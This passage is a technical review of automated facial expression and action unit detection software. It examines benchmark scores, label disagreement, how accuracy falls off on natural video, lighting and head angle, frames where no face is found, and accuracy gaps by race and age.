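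The data are part of the explanation. Cheong and colleagues used DISFA+, about 57,000 images of nine people who imitated facial movements on request and also reacted spontaneously to what they saw. With so few people, one or two unusual faces can shift an average. The DISFA+ test also covers twelve AUs, while the standard DISFA test covers only eight. Averaging the DISFA+ results over those eight raises OpenFace's score from 0.57 to 0.69 and Py-Feat's from 0.52 to 0.61. So the choice of AUs changes the scores a good deal but doesn't explain the reversal.

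Another cause is the threshold for counting a movement as present. A grade of 1, a trace of movement, counts as absent in the standard DISFA test but counted as present in the early experiments behind OpenFace. Suppose a recording has 100 frames with a clear smile and 60 with only a trace of one. A detector reports a smile in 80 of the clear frames, 40 of the faint ones and 20 frames where the face is at rest. Its F1 is 0.80 if a trace counts as a smile and 0.67 if it doesn't.

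LibreFace 2.0 may be a real example of this. Wu and colleagues also compared the programs' intensity scores with the coders' grades, using the intraclass correlation, for which 1 is perfect agreement. On DISFA, LibreFace 2.0 had the highest correlation of any program (0.885) but, oddly, the lowest yes-or-no F1 (0.34). Wu and colleagues converted continuous scores to yes or no with a cut-off of 0.5. If they applied that cut-off to intensities on a scale of 0 to 5, many faint movements would have counted as detections, whereas the ground truth counted only movements graded 2 or higher.

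Finally, a program may have been trained on the people it is tested on. OpenFace 2.0's developers trained it on BP4D, among other datasets, and it scores 0.70 there. Wu and colleagues list only 0.66 to 0.67 for three recent networks designed for this one task and tested on people kept out of their training. It seems unlikely that a set of linear classifiers from 2018 outperforms those networks, so the released version of OpenFace 2.0 had probably been trained on some of the 14 people in the test. OpenFace 3.0 and LibreFace 2.0 may also have been tested on people from their training data, since both were trained on DISFA, where they score 0.73 and 0.885.

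Training and test data may overlap for DISFA+ too. Cheong and colleagues kept their test datasets out of Py-Feat's training, but DISFA+ is an extension of DISFA, which Wu and colleagues list as training data for both Py-Feat and OpenFace 2.0. If some of the nine people in DISFA+ were also in DISFA, both programs had an advantage they wouldn't have with new participants.

### Easy and hard action units

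The average F1 is of little use to a researcher who needs only one or two AUs, because F1 varies much more between AUs than between programs. The table shows the DISFA+ results from Cheong and colleagues, including those for FACET, the discontinued commercial program.

| AU | Movement | OpenFace | Py-Feat (default) | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | lip corners pulled up | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
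| 6 | cheeks raised | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 25 | lips parted | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1 | inner brows raised | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 4 | brows lowered | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 26 | jaw dropped | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 9 | nose wrinkled | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 2 | outer brows raised | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 5 | upper eyelids raised | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 17 | chin raised | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
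| 15 | lip corners pulled down | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 20 | lips stretched sideways | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| | Average | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

OpenFace detects the two parts of a smile well but is nearly useless for AU20. This may be partly because AU20 is rare. If it appeared in 7% of frames, a program that always reported it would get an F1 of 0.13 by the formula above, and detectors have few examples of a rare AU to learn from. But none of the programs scores above 0.24 on AU20, so the movement itself is probably hard to recognize.

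Psychologists usually associate AU6 and AU12 with happiness, AU15 with sadness and AU20 with fear. A study that uses OpenFace to compare happy and sad expressions therefore measures the happy ones much more accurately. If it finds that only smiling differed between the groups, that result may be due entirely to the difference in accuracy.

Researchers can sometimes get a better score by choosing a different model. Py-Feat's support vector machine scores 0.60 for AU9, compared with 0.35 for the default classifier, but it returns only a yes or no.

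### Emotion labels

The usual AffectNet test has 4,000 pictures, 500 for each of the eight labels. Hu and colleagues report 60% accuracy for OpenFace 3.0 and 49% for LibreFace. Wu and colleagues got 54% and 42% with the released versions. Networks built only for this task do slightly better. *LaCoVL-FER* (2026) describes one that reaches 64.75%, almost the same as the best result in the OpenFace 3.0 paper a year earlier.

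The next table gives accuracy on four sets of pictures. RAF-DB contains photographs from the internet, SFEW contains film stills, and FER+ contains the FER-2013 pictures with new labels. Wu and colleagues left out the pictures of contempt when testing programs that have no contempt label, which made the task a little easier for those programs than for OpenFace 3.0.

| Program | AffectNet | RAF-DB | FER+ | SFEW |
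|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 30% | 53% | 57% | 27% |
| Py-Feat | 40% | 63% | 54% | 47% |
| LibreFace | 42% | 83% | 66% | 37% |
| LibreFace 2.0 | 48% | 83% | 69% | 33% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 54% | 55% | 45% | 34% |
| OpenAHBU | 64% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| *LaCoVL-FER* | 65% | 94% | 92% | – |

Most of the programs do best on pictures similar to their training images. OpenFace 3.0 was trained on AffectNet and is more accurate than the older toolkits on that dataset, but it comes last on FER+, whose pictures are small and grayscale. LibreFace does very well on RAF-DB, which was part of its training data.

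DeepFace is the least accurate tool on three of the four sets. Its 57% on FER+ is close to the figure Serengil reported in 2018 for his network on the original FER-2013 labels. On AffectNet, it scores 30% with seven possible labels, about twice what random guessing would achieve. Wu and colleagues add that neither the publications nor the code repository documents exactly what data the released model was trained on, so nobody outside the project can check for overlap with a test set.

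Cheong and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.55 for Py-Feat on 500 random pictures from AffectNet, well above its 40% accuracy in the later test. The two tests used different measures and different pictures. Chance could move a percentage based on 500 pictures by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. FACET scored 0.40 on the same 500 pictures, although it was the best of the programs at detecting AUs, so performance on AUs is evidently a poor guide to performance on emotional expressions.

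Happiness is the easiest label here too. Py-Feat's F1 score is 0.77 for happiness, while its scores for the other six labels range from 0.48 for fear to 0.55 for surprise. The better network in *LaCoVL-FER* still makes common errors, mostly confusing fear with surprise and disgust with anger.

### Disagreement between raters

Some of these errors are unavoidable, because people disagree about the labels. Suppose that six in ten raters would call a certain kind of picture "sad" and the other four would call it "neutral". AffectNet's developers initially assigned each picture to just one annotator, so about 60% of such pictures would carry the label "sad". A program can do no better than to answer "sad" every time, and it will be right 60% of the time. In general, if $p_{ik}$ is the share of raters who would give picture $i$ the label $k$, the highest accuracy that a program can expect on $N$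 pictures with one rater each is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k \, p_{ik}$$

More raters raise this ceiling. In a majority vote of ten people, "sad" would win about 73% of the time (splitting ties evenly), and in a vote of forty, about 90%. FER+ has ten raters for each picture and RAF-DB about forty, and the best networks exceed 90% on both. On AffectNet, accuracy has stalled near 65%. Label noise is probably one reason, but the test is also harder because it gives contempt and disgust as much weight as happiness.

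A program's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. In the example, two random raters agree on a picture only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but the program that always answers "sad" agrees with a random rater 60% of the time.

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven general vision-language models (programs that answer questions about pictures) with four psychology experts who had rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits for the intensity of 40 emotions. It measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. Pairs of experts averaged only 0.20 overall, and 0.47 on the five emotions where they agreed most. On those five, the models averaged 0.55 against individual experts. A stricter comparison,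 in which the average of three experts predicts the fourth, gives 0.56.

When people disagree about an emotion, an answer scored as wrong may still match some of their labels. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, used film clips that ten people had each labeled with one of seven emotions. They fine-tuned a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and tested it on 11,697 clips. The model chose the majority's label for 75% of the clips and a label chosen by at least one other person for another 16%. For the remaining 9%, it gave a label that none of the ten people had chosen or no answer at all.

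Some of those minority matches would occur by chance, since a model that often outputs "neutral" will often match some rater's vote. Pandey and colleagues therefore shuffled the model's wrong answers among clips with the same majority label and the same number of votes for it. Where the raters had disagreed, 69% of the model's actual errors matched a minority vote, compared with 41% after shuffling. The errors apparently reflected some of the same ambiguity that divided the raters.

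Ambiguity explains only some of the model's errors. Even on clips where all ten people agreed on the emotion, its average recall across the seven emotions was 82%, compared with 52% where only six agreed. The test is also easier than ordinary life, because it excludes about a quarter of the clips in the full collection, those where no label received six votes.

AU labels also depend on human judgment. The LibreFace paper describes two experts grading DISFA, but according to Wu and colleagues, one coder graded every frame and a second coded only ten of the 27 people as a check. If so, most of the DISFA labels reflect one person's judgment, and a program trained on them can score higher by learning that coder's habits.

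### Comparison with general multimodal models

Researchers could also use a general multimodal model instead of a specialized tool to label facial expressions. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 test pictures from AffectNet, RAF-DB, FERPlus (another name for FER+) and SFEW, with the list of possible labels in the prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, 62%.

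Gemini scored 48%, 73%, 68% and 47% on the four sets. The pictures are largely the same ones that Wu and colleagues used, so the results are roughly comparable. Gemini beats DeepFace and Py-Feat on all four sets, though it only narrowly beats Py-Feat on SFEW. It beats OpenFace 3.0 on all but AffectNet and loses to LibreFace on RAF-DB. The best general model and the best of the five older toolkits are never much more than four percentage points apart on any dataset. The specialized networks and OpenAHBU remained far ahead, but the general models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

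Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored only 23%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these errors to blurry pictures, which the models tended to label "neutral". Blurry pictures are unlikely to be the full explanation, because GPT-4o got 12.7% on AffectNet, and answering "neutral" for every picture would give 12.5%. Such a result may reflect how the model responded to the prompt more than what it could detect in a face.

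The wording of a prompt can determine how well a model scores. In the data that Hallmen and colleagues reanalyzed, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than chance on the five main emotions when the prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face. Without that requirement, it reached a kappa of 0.43 on the same pictures. Scores also depend on how the answer is read. The eleven models that Hallmen and colleagues ran themselves averaged 0.43 when the models wrote out their ratings. The figure of 0.55 came from asking about one emotion at a time and recording the probability of "yes". On real photographs of posed expressions, the gain from this method was small and inconsistent.

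The case for using general models is weaker for AUs, because a model that names emotions well may be unable to report facial movements. *FEALLM* (2025) describes a multimodal model adapted for faces. When its training included only summaries of emotion, it scored 59 on expressions and 0 on AUs. Adding descriptions of facial movement to the training raised the AU score to 59. A psychologist who needs counts of AU4 would therefore need to test a general model on that task before relying on it.

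### Reading a benchmark score

Users sometimes misread even a correct figure. For AU intensity, OpenFace 2.0 has a published concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.73 on DISFA. *Stress can be detected during emotion-evoking smartphone use* presents this as "an agreement of 73%" between the program and human coders. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* cites the same number correctly, as a coefficient. The CCC compares two sets of scores, $x$ and $y$, by their correlation $\rho$, their standard deviations $\sigma$ and their means $\mu$:

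$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC falls when one set of scores is consistently higher than the other. If a program scores every frame exactly one point above the coder, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the CCC is 2/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. The program and the coder give different scores on every frame, so it would be wrong to call this "an agreement of 67%".

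A benchmark score measures how one version of a program, with one threshold, performs on one set of people. It doesn't show how the program will perform in worse light or with the head turned, and it can hide large differences between groups. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, found that some of the more accurate networks they tested were also among the most biased.

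Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. If a program can't detect AU20 in well-lit laboratory recordings, it is unlikely to detect it in webcam video recorded at home. A high score, such as an F1 of 0.83 for AU12, is only a reason to have a trained coder check a sample of the study's own video.

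## How much accuracy is lost with natural expressions and ordinary video?

The people in laboratory test sets mostly sit still and look at the camera in even light. In posed sets they also make expressions on request, and these tend to be strong and complete. Someone asked to look angry will lower the brows and tighten the eyelids and lips all at once, then hold the pose. The same person reading an annoying email may only lower the brows for half a second while looking down at a phone.

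Posed faces are easier for a program to classify because strong movements change more pixels and a complete combination of movements fits only one emotion label. A lowered brow alone could just as well come from concentration or bright sunlight. Many posed pictures also don't look genuinely emotional to human observers, according to *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a critique of their use in emotion research.

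Natural expressions and ordinary video are separate difficulties. Someone laughing at a film in a laboratory makes a spontaneous expression under ideal recording conditions, while an actor's publicity photograph online shows a posed one. Even "in-the-wild" collections such as AffectNet and RAF-DB contain posed pictures.

### Emotion labels on posed and spontaneous expressions

In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) ran FACET, a discontinued commercial program, on 3,812 videos. It chose the intended emotion from six options for 70% of the posed videos and 45% of the spontaneous ones, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

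Accuracy on individual collections ranged from 26% to 97%, and the ranges for posed and spontaneous expressions overlapped. FACET was right on 34% of videos in GEMEP, in which actors play out emotional scenes, but 58% in UT Dallas, which shows students reacting to film clips. Whether an expression is posed therefore seems to matter less than how closely it matches the standard combination of AUs for its emotion. Krumhuber and colleagues scored each video on this match. Posed videos averaged 51 and spontaneous ones 34, and the score explained 26% of the variance in whether FACET identified the emotion correctly. The 26% may be too high because both the AU scores and the emotion labels came from FACET.

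Part of the gap comes from the recordings. The spontaneous videos contained more head movement, and accuracy fell when people tilted their heads or moved across the frame.

Another part may come from the labels. In a posed video, the label is the emotion the person was told to show. The researchers who made the UT Dallas collection labelled its videos by their own judgment, so an answer counted as wrong may still be a reasonable description of the face. When 124 people judged 162 of the videos, their answers matched the labels 65% of the time, the same as FACET's, and they too did better on the posed ones.

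Other comparisons are less favorable to software. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) used 467 posed and 470 spontaneous videos. Fourteen human raters chose the intended label 72% of the time, while the programs ranged from 48% to 62%, with FACET the best. Most programs did worse on the spontaneous videos, even though the mix of emotions there should have helped them. Of those 470 videos, 196 were labeled "happiness", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 42%, compared with 17% on the posed videos. Only three spontaneous videos were labeled "anger", too few to judge how well the programs recognize spontaneous anger.

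By contrast, *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues) found that the program did better than people on posed expressions that followed the textbook pattern and equally well on spontaneous ones. Whether programs or people do better evidently depends on the videos and program chosen.

Weak expressions may be the bigger problem for researchers with ordinary footage. In an experiment by Yitzhak and colleagues, cited by Dupré and colleagues, FACET's forerunner CERT recognized 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. Human accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%, so the subtle faces still contained enough information for people to recognize the emotion, but CERT couldn't use it.

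Posed faces can also mislead about which emotions are easy to recognize. In *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, people recognized negative emotions better than positive ones in posed expressions, but positive emotions better in spontaneous ones.

### Action units on YouTube and in conversation

These emotion tests used commercial programs. In *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, Namba, Sato and colleagues (2021) compared AU scores from OpenFace 2.0, the free AFAR toolbox and the commercial FaceReader 7. The posed videos showed nine adults from DISFA+ acting out six emotions. The natural videos were 30 YouTube clips, plus recordings of 96 people who had just met and were talking in groups of three. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

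| Program | Posed | YouTube | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| AFAR | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| FaceReader 7 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

FaceReader did worst on the posed faces, so posing doesn't help every program. For OpenFace and AFAR, Namba and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three sets and took this as support for using the tools on new kinds of video. That conclusion seems too strong, because their test treated each AU as one observation. This gave only 8 to 13 values per set for OpenFace, and a test that small can easily miss a drop of 0.09.

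The averages also cover different AUs in each set, so it is fairer to compare OpenFace's average over the six that appear in all three (AUs 1, 2, 4, 6, 12 and 15). The next table shows this average with OpenFace's correction for a person's typical face switched on, which is the default, and switched off.

| OpenFace, six shared AUs | Posed | YouTube | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction on | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
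| Correction off | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Turning off the correction, which is on by default, roughly doubles the gap between posed and natural video. The correction had lowered the posed scores, presumably because short posed clips contain too few neutral frames. For AU2, the posed AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.91 without it.

Accuracy falls much more for some AUs than for others. OpenFace's AUC for AU12, the raising of the lip corners in a smile, was 0.89 on posed faces and 0.93 in conversation. For AU4, the lowering of the brow, AUC fell from 0.92 on posed faces to 0.78 on YouTube and 0.60 in conversation. Researchers studying conversations could therefore use OpenFace to detect smiles fairly well, but would learn very little from it about frowns.

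Speech is one likely cause of the lost accuracy, although the comparison did not analyze speech and silence separately. OpenFace's AUC for AU25, the parting of the lips, dropped from 0.94 on posed faces to 0.54 on YouTube clips, where people often talk to the camera. FaceReader reached 0.71 on the same clips, so the movement was at least partly visible.

Talking also breaks up combinations of movements that usually occur together in posed expressions. Namba and colleagues measured this by comparing the correlation between two AUs in a program's output with their correlation in the human coding:

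$$\text{bias}_{xy} = r(\text{predicted}_x, \text{predicted}_y) - r(\text{coded}_x, \text{coded}_y)$$

A positive value means that the program links the two movements too closely. For AU1 and AU2, the inner and outer parts of a brow raise, the bias was above 0.45 in all three programs. In the natural recordings, the two often occurred separately, perhaps because speakers use their eyebrows for emphasis. OpenFace also linked AU25 too closely with AU6 and AU12 (a bias above 0.42), so opening the mouth to speak may raise OpenFace's smile scores.

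### Changes in lighting, covered faces and turned heads

Many things change at once in natural video, but Cheong and colleagues changed one at a time in the test pictures for Py-Feat, starting with brightness. They multiplied each picture's brightness by a random factor, between 0.1 and 0.8 for dark versions and between 1.2 and 1.9 for bright ones.

Most of the neural networks that find the face, place the landmarks and choose the default emotion label still performed fairly well. Performance fell much more for the models that use HOG features, which include all of Py-Feat's AU detectors and its alternative emotion classifier. Py-Feat's AU scores are therefore likely to lose more accuracy in a dim room than its default emotion labels.

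This is surprising at first, because HOG should be good at ignoring brightness. It usually divides each gradient (a difference between neighboring pixels) by the overall strength of the gradients nearby. If $g_i$ is one gradient and lighting multiplies every pixel by $c$, the factor cancels:

$$\frac{c\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c\,g_j)^2}} = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

But an ordinary digital picture stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the cancellation fails at both ends of that range. For example, the skin of a cheek might have a value of 200, the fold beside the mouth 180 and a faint wrinkle 197.

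| Brightness factor | Cheek | Fold | Faint wrinkle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 200 | 180 | 197 |
| 1.5 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

In the bright version, every value reaches the maximum and both lines vanish. The fold survives in the dark version, but rounding erases the wrinkle. A model that uses only gradients loses the detail it relies on, but a neural network may still use larger patterns, such as the dark shape of an open mouth. Neural networks also tend to learn from larger and more varied sets of images. OpenFace 2.0 uses HOG features too and probably has the same weakness.

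Real lighting can be harder than this test. A window to one side of the face casts a shadow along the nose, and the shadow's edge adds a gradient that rescaling cannot remove.

The black patches that Cheong and colleagues placed over parts of the face harmed different scores depending on the region.

| Covered region | AUs detected less well | Emotion labels detected less well |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | anger, fear, sadness, surprise |
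| Nose | 4, 9, 17, 20, 26 | anger, disgust, fear, sadness |
| Mouth | 4, 12, 15, 20, 25, 26 | disgust, happiness, neutral |

Emotion labels lost even more accuracy than AUs. Landmarks and head pose stayed fairly accurate, but the program often failed to find the face, especially when the nose was covered. A hand, cup or microphone in front of the nose could therefore remove the frame from the data.

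The experiment did not include glasses, which cover much less of the face than the black patch and usually leave the brows visible. However, thick frames or reflections could hide the eye wrinkles that mark AU6.

The pictures used to test Py-Feat on head rotation came from *Viewpoint Robustness of Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (Namba, Sato and Yoshikawa, 2021), in which twelve people imitated facial expressions while cameras recorded them from the front and at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Py-Feat's AU detection tended to get worse as the angle increased. It still detected most AUs reasonably well, but at 45 degrees its performance dropped substantially for AUs 9, 12, 17 and 26. AU12, which is used to measure smiles, is among the most reliable scores in frontal video, so a camera placed well to the side can make even smile measurements inaccurate.

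Hu and colleagues report emotion accuracy by head angle for OpenFace 3.0 and two networks built only for emotion labels, using AffectNet pictures.

| Head angle | OpenFace 3.0 | DDAMFN (larger network) | EfficientFace (smaller network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15° | 60.2% | 62.7% | 58.9% |
| 15–45° | 58.2% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| over 45° | 58.6% | 57.4% | 54.0% |

OpenFace 3.0 loses less than two points between the first row and the last, while the other networks lose about five. Hu and colleagues credit its training on gaze, which included many turned heads. That is plausible, but its lead of about one point over DDAMFN at the widest angles could be chance, since even 1,000 pictures would leave a margin of error of three points either way. Hu and colleagues don't break down AU results by angle, so the result doesn't show that OpenFace 3.0 can score a smile from the side.

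### Comparison with muscle activity

All of these tests use human judgments of pictures as the ground truth. Electromyography (EMG) provides an alternative, using electrodes on the skin to record a muscle's electrical activity even when the movement is too small to see. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* (Hsu and Sato, 2023) used EMG to test whether software can detect mimicry, such as the slight smile people often make when they see someone else smile.

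Fifty young women in Japan watched a model smile or frown in 60 three-second trials. Half the trials showed a recording of the model and half showed a live image. Electrodes measured activity in the zygomaticus major, the muscle that produces AU12, while a hidden camera filmed the participant's face. Hsu and Sato then calculated how much the muscle signal and the AU12 scores from FaceReader 9, Py-Feat 0.6 and OpenFace 2.2 changed in each trial. They subtracted the average during the first second, when the model's face was neutral, from the average during the last half second.

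| Program | F1 for mimicry | Recall | Share of non-mimicry left alone | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Py-Feat | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| FaceReader 9 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| OpenFace | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Py-Feat and FaceReader were only slightly better than guessing at detecting mimicry on a single trial, with balanced accuracy of 0.55 to 0.57. Their F1 scores were above 0.6, but the published precision and recall imply that mimicry occurred in about 57% of the trials. A program that reported mimicry every time would therefore have had a higher F1 than either, at 2 × 0.57/1.57, or about 0.72.

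The correlations are more encouraging. FaceReader's scores explained about 25% of the variance in muscle activity, OpenFace's about 20% and Py-Feat's about 11% (the squared correlations). Many responses were so close to zero that a little noise could make a rise look like a fall, but the programs tracked larger responses to some extent. Mimicry is also an unusually hard test, since human observers often can't see it either.

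Averaging over many trials helped all three programs reproduce the main EMG finding, that people mimic a live smile more strongly than a recorded one. But EMG also showed that people smiled more at recorded smiles than at recorded frowns, a difference that neither FaceReader nor OpenFace detected. OpenFace also showed more smiling at live frowns than at recorded ones, but EMG did not.

In 45% of the trials, OpenFace returned zero for AU12 in every frame, although it had found the face with high confidence and its other AU scores looked normal. Leaving those trials out raised its F1 to 0.73, but it then reported mimicry in about three quarters of the trials that had none. Hsu and Sato don't identify the cause of the zeros, but short clips may have contributed. They cut the video into three-second clips of about 90 frames, and OpenFace's documentation recommends 300 for its correction.

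The electrodes themselves caused errors, and other small objects on a face may do the same. With electrodes and tape on the brow, all three programs detected AU4 no better than chance. FaceReader can score each half of the face separately, and its F1 for smile mimicry was 0.57 on the side with the cheek electrode and 0.63 on the other.

The scores also lagged behind muscle activity, by 33 to 100 milliseconds for OpenFace and 167 to 333 milliseconds for FaceReader. These delays don't affect a count of smiles, but they matter in a study of who smiled first.

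### Videos recorded at home

*Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale* (Bishay, February 2026) describes a much larger test, with 7,805 videos and about 10.5 million frames. People around the world had recorded themselves over the internet while watching advertisements, and trained FACS coders had labeled the AUs. Bishay works for iMotions, which sells AFFDEX 2.0, the program that performed best. The free programs in the test were OpenFace 2.0 and the original LibreFace. The newer OpenFace 3.0 was not included.

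| Program | Average AUC | Average balanced accuracy | AUC for smiles | AUC for AU15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFDEX 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| OpenFace 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| LibreFace | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

AFFDEX's lead may be smaller than it appears. Its developer, Affectiva, had released part of this collection years earlier as the Affectiva-MIT Facial Expression Dataset. AFFDEX may therefore have been trained on similar videos, or even on videos of some of the same people, a possibility Bishay doesn't address.

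The result for OpenFace 2.0 is easier to believe because its average AUC has been nearly the same on three very different sets of natural video. The average of 0.72 here matches those for YouTube and conversation in the 2021 comparison, although the AUs differ somewhat. OpenFace again detected smiles far better than most other movements.

Home recordings combine poor light, cheap cameras, small faces and video compression, and this benchmark can't separate their effects. None of the experiments described here varied only compression. Compression usually removes fine detail first, so it probably obscures wrinkles more than large movements such as a dropped jaw.

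### Frames without a detected face

LibreFace found a face in only 83% of the frames in the iMotions test, compared with about 95% for OpenFace and AFFDEX, even though most people were facing the camera. Bishay compared AU scores only on frames where all three programs had found a face. This makes the comparison fair, but it discards at least 17% of the video, probably including many of the most difficult frames, so all three scores are likely to be too high. In the group conversations that Namba and colleagues used, the camera failed to capture the face properly in 23% of the frames.

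These gaps are rarely random, because the movement that hides a face is often part of the behavior under study. People throw their heads back when they laugh, look down when they are ashamed and put a hand to their face when they are thinking, so frames showing laughter, shame or thought are more likely to be missing.

The resulting error is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the true share of frames with a smile, $d_1$ the share of smiling frames in which the program finds the face, and $d_0$ the same share for the other frames. The share of smiles among the remaining frames is

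$$\hat{p} = \frac{p\,d_1}{p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_0}$$

This equals $p$ only when $d_1 = d_0$, unless the video has no smiles or only smiles. Suppose a program finds the face in 70% of smiling frames, because people move when they laugh, and in 95% of other frames. Participants smile in 40% of frames during a comedy and in 10% during a documentary.

| Film | True share of smiles | Share after missing frames |
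|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 40% | 33% |
| Documentary | 10% | 8% |
| Difference | 30 points | 25 points |

In this example, the measured effect of the comedy shrinks by a sixth even though the program detects smiles perfectly. Longer recordings wouldn't help, because the same kinds of frames would be missing.

Detection also depends on the person and the equipment. In tests by Cheong and colleagues, the average precision of Py-Feat's default face detector (a score from 0 to 1) was 0.76 on easy pictures and 0.35 on hard ones, with small, upside-down or mostly hidden faces. They add that programs are often worse at finding faces with darker skin. Someone in a dim room with an old laptop will lose more frames than someone in a bright office with a good camera. Many studies exclude participants with too many missing frames, which can make the sample less representative because it removes the people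 who move most or have the worst equipment.

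## Do the tools make more errors for some races or for one sex?

A program that detects every face may still classify some people's expressions less accurately than others'. Li and colleagues tested DeepFace and the commercial program FaceReader 9 for this problem on two collections of Western faces and two of Taiwanese faces.

### DeepFace and FaceReader on Western and Taiwanese faces

One Western collection, KDEF, shows 70 white adults in their twenties. Li and colleagues used only the white adults from the other, RaFD. One Taiwanese collection shows 29 professional performers aged 19 to 67, and the other shows 20 young and 41 older adults. Everyone posed the emotions on request in good light, and the main test used pictures in which they faced the camera. Li and colleagues kept only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. Too few pictures of disgust and fear remained to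 analyze, and neutral Taiwanese faces had no ratings, so the comparison covers four emotions.

DeepFace labeled 87.1% of the Western faces and 76.5% of the Taiwanese faces correctly. FaceReader got 99.6% and 89.0%, although Li and colleagues used its East Asian model for the Taiwanese pictures.

| Emotion | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
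| Happy | 100% | 88.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Surprised | 68.2% | 65.2% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Angry | 85.7% | 61.8% | 98.2% | 64.7% |
| Sad | 79.1% | 47.8% | 100% | 58.7% |
| All pictures | 87.1% | 76.5% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| Average of the four emotions | 83.2% | 65.8% | 99.6% | 78.0% |

The largest gaps are for sadness and anger. The totals understate the gaps because happy faces, the easiest to recognize, make up about 57% of the Taiwanese pictures and 41% of the Western ones. When all four emotions are weighted equally, as in the last row, DeepFace's gap grows from 11 points to 17 and FaceReader's from 11 to 22.

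Some of DeepFace's accuracy gap between Taiwanese and Western faces is due to age, because only the Taiwanese collections include older adults. DeepFace was right on 79.9% of the young Taiwanese faces and 61.0% of the older ones. Excluding the older faces reduces the gap from 11 percentage points to 7, or from 17 to 12 with the emotions weighted equally, so age accounts for roughly a third of it. Age matters most for anger, where the gap shrinks from 24 points to 8, and makes no difference for sadness. DeepFace recognized 46% of sad young Taiwanese faces and 79% of sad Western ones, though each figure is based on only about 40 pictures.

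Differences between the races could also reflect differences between the photo collections, because no collection includes both groups and each had its own photographers and instructions. DeepFace scored 93% on KDEF and 81% on RaFD, although both show white adults. It scored 82% on the Taiwanese performers, slightly better than on RaFD. With the emotions weighted equally, the two Western collections differ by 11 points and the two Taiwanese ones by 13, so the 17-point gap between the races is not much larger than the gap a change of collection can produce.

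The 90% rule was probably less strict for some of the Taiwanese pictures, too. Raters of the Western faces picked one emotion for each, while raters of the Taiwanese faces scored the strength of every emotion, and Li and colleagues treated the highest score as the rater's choice. For the collection with many older adults, they had only four sets of average scores, one for each combination of the raters' sex and age group, and averages can hide disagreement. If 60% of the raters in every group found a face mainly sad and 40% found it mainly angry, sadness would probably have the highest average in all four sets, and the picture would pass with "100% agreement". The same split would have excluded a picture from KDEF. DeepFace did worst on this collection, and some of its errors there may also be on faces that people found ambiguous.

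These objections weaken the case for a racial gap but don't refute it. FaceReader made one error on 241 Western pictures from two unrelated collections, but scored 93% and 78% on the Taiwanese pictures. Differences in posing or photography would have to be large to explain that gap.

Li and colleagues conclude that measurements of happiness are invariant across races and safe to use in cross-cultural research, but their own results for DeepFace contradict this. It missed 30 of 261 happy Taiwanese faces and none of the 98 Western ones. If it missed Western faces at the Taiwanese rate, the chance of it missing none would be below one in 100,000. The gap is almost as large without the older adults, since DeepFace recognized 89.2% of the happy young Taiwanese faces. In a study where Taiwanese and Western participants smiled equally often, DeepFace could therefore detect about a tenth fewer smiles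 among the Taiwanese participants. FaceReader's recognition rate of 95.5% comes closer to supporting the conclusion.

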